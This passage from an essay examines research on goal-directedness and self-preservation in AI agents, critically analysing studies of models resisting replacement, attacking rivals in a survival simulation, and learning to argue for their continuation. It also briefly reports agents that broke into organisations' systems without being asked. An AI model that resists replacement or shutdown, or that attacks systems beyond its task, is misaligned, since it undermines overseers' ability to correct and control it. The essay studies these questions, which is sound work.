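Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

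The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable feature of a model and distinct from ability. But a low score is hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and that the tests cover only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be putting another goal, such as finishing promptly, ahead of the one in the prompt.

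A high score doesn't show much about agency either. A thermostat would presumably score 1, since it always does everything it can to reach the set temperature. The measure is useful for comparing systems we already have some reason to call agents, but we can't use it to determine which systems are agents.

### A key that opens nothing

We can test whether a model is pursuing a goal or following habits from its training text by making the two conflict. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model did about equally well when they rotated or reflected the maze, or swapped the start and the goal, as we would expect if it was steering by the goal's position rather than by a habit such as preferring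 to go right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in every run.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Because the model had the whole map, it had no need to take the key in case there was a door it hadn't noticed, as a person might. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, both the goal in the prompt and an association from human text influenced the model, and the goal usually had the stronger influence.

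They also looked inside the model. They trained a second, much smaller network to work out from the model's internal activity what was in each square of the maze, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. When the model made a bad move, that move would have been a good one on the decoded map in 58 per cent of cases on average. So many of its mistakes may have come from a blurred picture of the maze and not from any lack of direction. (Chance would produce some of this agreement, since there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good.)

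To test whether the model uses this internal map to choose its moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model's own position was different. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all the network's layers at once, either where the network processes the text of the map or just before it gives its answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the map is similar to giving it another map, so it remains uncertain whether the decoded map guides the model's moves or merely accompanies them.

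### Tasks that take hours

We can learn little from towers and mazes about the long, untidy work that people now give to AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares models with skilled people on tasks of different lengths. For each model, it estimates how long a person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in May that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

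These figures bear on agency because something usually goes wrong in a long task, and a system that could only recite familiar text would often get stuck. But they measure success rather than need, and METR set all the tasks. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of AI agents' goals, leaving the agents to choose only their sub-goals and plans. Those choices can still lead to actions far from what anyone wanted. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. However, an agent may adopt a goal of its own as a means to one that people gave it, such as a good score on a test.

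### Characters that run out of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests whether language models behave as if they had needs. Models controlled characters on a simulated 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. A character used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. The program removed any character that ran out of energy. Characters could also share energy, reproduce, and kill one another for energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the models to survive.

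When food was plentiful, the characters gathered it and reproduced. The researchers then made conditions harder in two experiments. In the first, they put two characters next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other character in 83 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. In the second, they told the models to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always went for it when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when poison lay in the way. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 went for it every time in both conditions.

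Masumori and Ikegami call their results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but the wording of their instructions suggests a simpler explanation. They told each model that if its energy ran out, "you die and are removed from the world". Human writing contains many stories about starving people, and the characters usually try to stay alive. A model that has learned to continue such stories will produce a struggle for survival whether or not it has anything to lose. Masumori and Ikegami also think that the models picked up their survival strategies from human text. If so, the needs behind the behaviour may belong only to the people who wrote that text.

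The effect of adding one sentence to the prompt supports this explanation. When the researchers added "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 per cent to 17 per cent. They suggest that the earlier attacks were therefore not just strategic game-playing. But the sentence gave the character no more energy, and telling a starving woman that she is in a game would not make her less hungry. It seems more likely that the model was continuing one kind of story without the sentence and a different kind with it. The evidence is thin either way. The percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have gone from five attacks to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the sentence.

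Another problem with the poison experiment is that even a system that cared only about the treasure might have refused to cross, because it would have expected to die before getting there. The instructions said that anyone who stepped on the poison would die soon. GPT-4.1 averaged about 7 steps towards the treasure when there was poison and 14 when there was none, so its characters probably died on the way.

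Nothing happens to a language model when its character dies. The program deletes an entry from a list, and the same model goes on controlling the other characters.

### Survival as a means and survival as a source of goals

Suppose an AI agent clearly does take steps to stop people switching it off. There is a well-known reason to expect this that has nothing to do with being alive. A robot that has to water the plants every day can't do it if somebody switches it off, so if it plans well, it may try to stay on to keep watering them. This is instrumental self-preservation, because survival is a means to something else.

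On the self-maintenance account, a system has goals because it maintains itself, rather than maintaining itself in order to achieve its goals. Sugar is a goal for a bacterium because it helps keep the bacterium going. We can call this constitutive self-preservation.

Most research on AI agents is about instrumental agency. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for both agency and self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports the property but has serious limitations. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues define agency by features such as planning, using tools and pursuing goals, and they treat self-preservation as a special case of seeking power. Even excellent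 evidence for both properties, defined this way, would not show that any system's goals came from its own continuation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly concludes that existing tests show behaviour resembling self-preservation can appear as a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals, but do not demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's.

Survival can also be a system's final goal without being the source of its goals. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, describes two kinds of simple agent that move around a grid containing a trap that shuts them down:

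survival as the goal: maximise the expected total of γᵗ × aliveₜ

survival as a means: maximise the expected total of γᵗ × rₜ

Here aliveₜ is 1 if the agent still exists at step t and 0 if it doesn't, rₜ is its reward from a task at that step, and γ is the discount, as in Q-learning. Both agents will avoid the trap, one because it is trying to keep existing and the other because it can't earn rewards if it stops existing. Altman argues that they can behave so similarly that an observer can't reliably tell them apart.

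But Altman gave the first agent its goal, just as Ashby set the homeostat's limits. So even a perfect method for detecting which systems have survival as their final goal would not show which systems have goals that arise from maintaining themselves.

Altman does not yet have such a method. He looked for statistical patterns in records of how the agents moved, and in a 10-by-10 grid these patterns separated the two kinds completely. However, the method mistook 40 to 75 per cent of the agents he had designed to mimic the first kind for agents of that kind. The difference almost vanished in a 50-by-50 grid, and the method failed in another simulated world. Altman describes extending it to language models as an open challenge.

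### Self-preservation that serves no task

If a system protects itself even when its survival doesn't help with any task, it can't be doing so for the sake of a task. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this so far in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They told a language model that it was an AI system already in use, gave it test scores for itself and for a replacement that was slightly better on average, and asked whether to switch. They then gave the same model the same scores but told it that it was the replacement.

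A model would often argue, as the old system, that a gain of a point or two did not justify the cost and risk of a change, and then argue, as the new system, that the same gain was too valuable to miss. Whether the improvement is worth the trouble of switching doesn't depend on which system is answering. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often each of 23 models reversed itself in this way over 1,000 scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 models exceeded 40 per cent. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered one Qwen model's rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. In a smaller test with six models, the reversals continued even when the old system was a known security risk.

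We can easily explain these results as advocacy. The prompt assigned the models the "self" they defended, and when it gave them the other role, they recommended scrapping the system they had defended, much as a barrister would argue just as hard for either side. It is difficult to explain the results as instrumental self-preservation, because the prompt gives the model no task that only the old system could finish.

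The researchers also asked the models to judge the same scores as outsiders. Models playing the new system mostly agreed with the outsider's verdict, while those with the highest rates often disagreed with it when playing the old system. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the reversals come mainly from resistance to replacement rather than self-promotion. But the new system was better on average, so a model arguing for it would often agree with the outsider anyway. A better check would be to have the model represent one of two printer manufacturers. If it changed sides just as often, the original results would be evidence of advocacy rather than self-preservation.

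Low rates are also ambiguous. When the researchers used the models' real names and published test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores, which looks more like deference than impartiality. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures what models choose but not their motives.

Models can also learn self-preserving behaviour from the text they are trained on. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on written answers that defended the models' continued operation, for example on the grounds that shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models were then tested in 36 scenarios, each with a conversation of up to eight turns. In one that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its own continuation but did not refuse anything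 or deceive anyone. The training did not make shutdown any worse for these models, so they had learned to talk about a need without acquiring one.

### What would tell the explanations apart

If an AI system preserved itself without having a task, that would rule out only the explanation that it does so to complete a task. To distinguish the other explanations, we would also have to vary what the system reads about its situation and what it actually depends on.

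| Why the system protects itself | If survival no longer helps with any task | If the prompt no longer mentions death or replacement | If the system comes to depend on something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| To complete a task | It stops | It continues if it can tell that shutdown would end the task | It protects the new thing if the task requires it |
| Because training made survival its final goal | It continues | It continues if it recognises a threat | It protects the new thing if it recognises the change |
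| Because it is imitating people or playing a part | It continues if the wording invites it | It probably stops | It probably takes no notice |
| Because its goals arise from maintaining itself | It continues | It continues | The new thing becomes good for it, and it begins to seek it |

A test could help distinguish an agent that has needs from one that imitates stories about survival. Copies of an agent would run on rented servers after finishing their work. Nobody would have told them to stay on or mentioned shutdown, and all of them would have permission to earn money by doing small jobs. Some copies would be running out of money for the server, which they could discover by checking the account. Others would have a full account and a file that wrongly says it is nearly empty. If the agent is imitating stories about survival, the alarming file should affect it more than an unannounced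 fall in the balance. If it has needs, it should check the account and respond to the actual balance.

No study seems to have tried this with a language model agent. Everyday use provides some evidence. A coding agent that has finished its work normally reports back and stops, whereas a cat that has eaten a mouse will look for food again by evening. But the software usually ends the agent's loop once it reports back, so the agent can't do anything else.

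Even if an agent passed the test, we might not know whether survival was its final goal or the source of its goals, because both explanations predict that it would look after whatever it ran on. A robot vacuum cleaner also responds to its actual battery charge without any mention of death. To learn more, we would have to examine how the agent is organised and whether its own activity maintains that organisation, as the self-maintenance theorist said earlier.

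An agent's failure to keep itself running might be easier to interpret than its success. If an agent had the means to keep running and could see that its money was running out, but did nothing once its work was over, it would be hard to believe that continuing to exist mattered to it. Someone who accepts Butlin's or Dennett's account of agency could still say that it was an agent while it was working.
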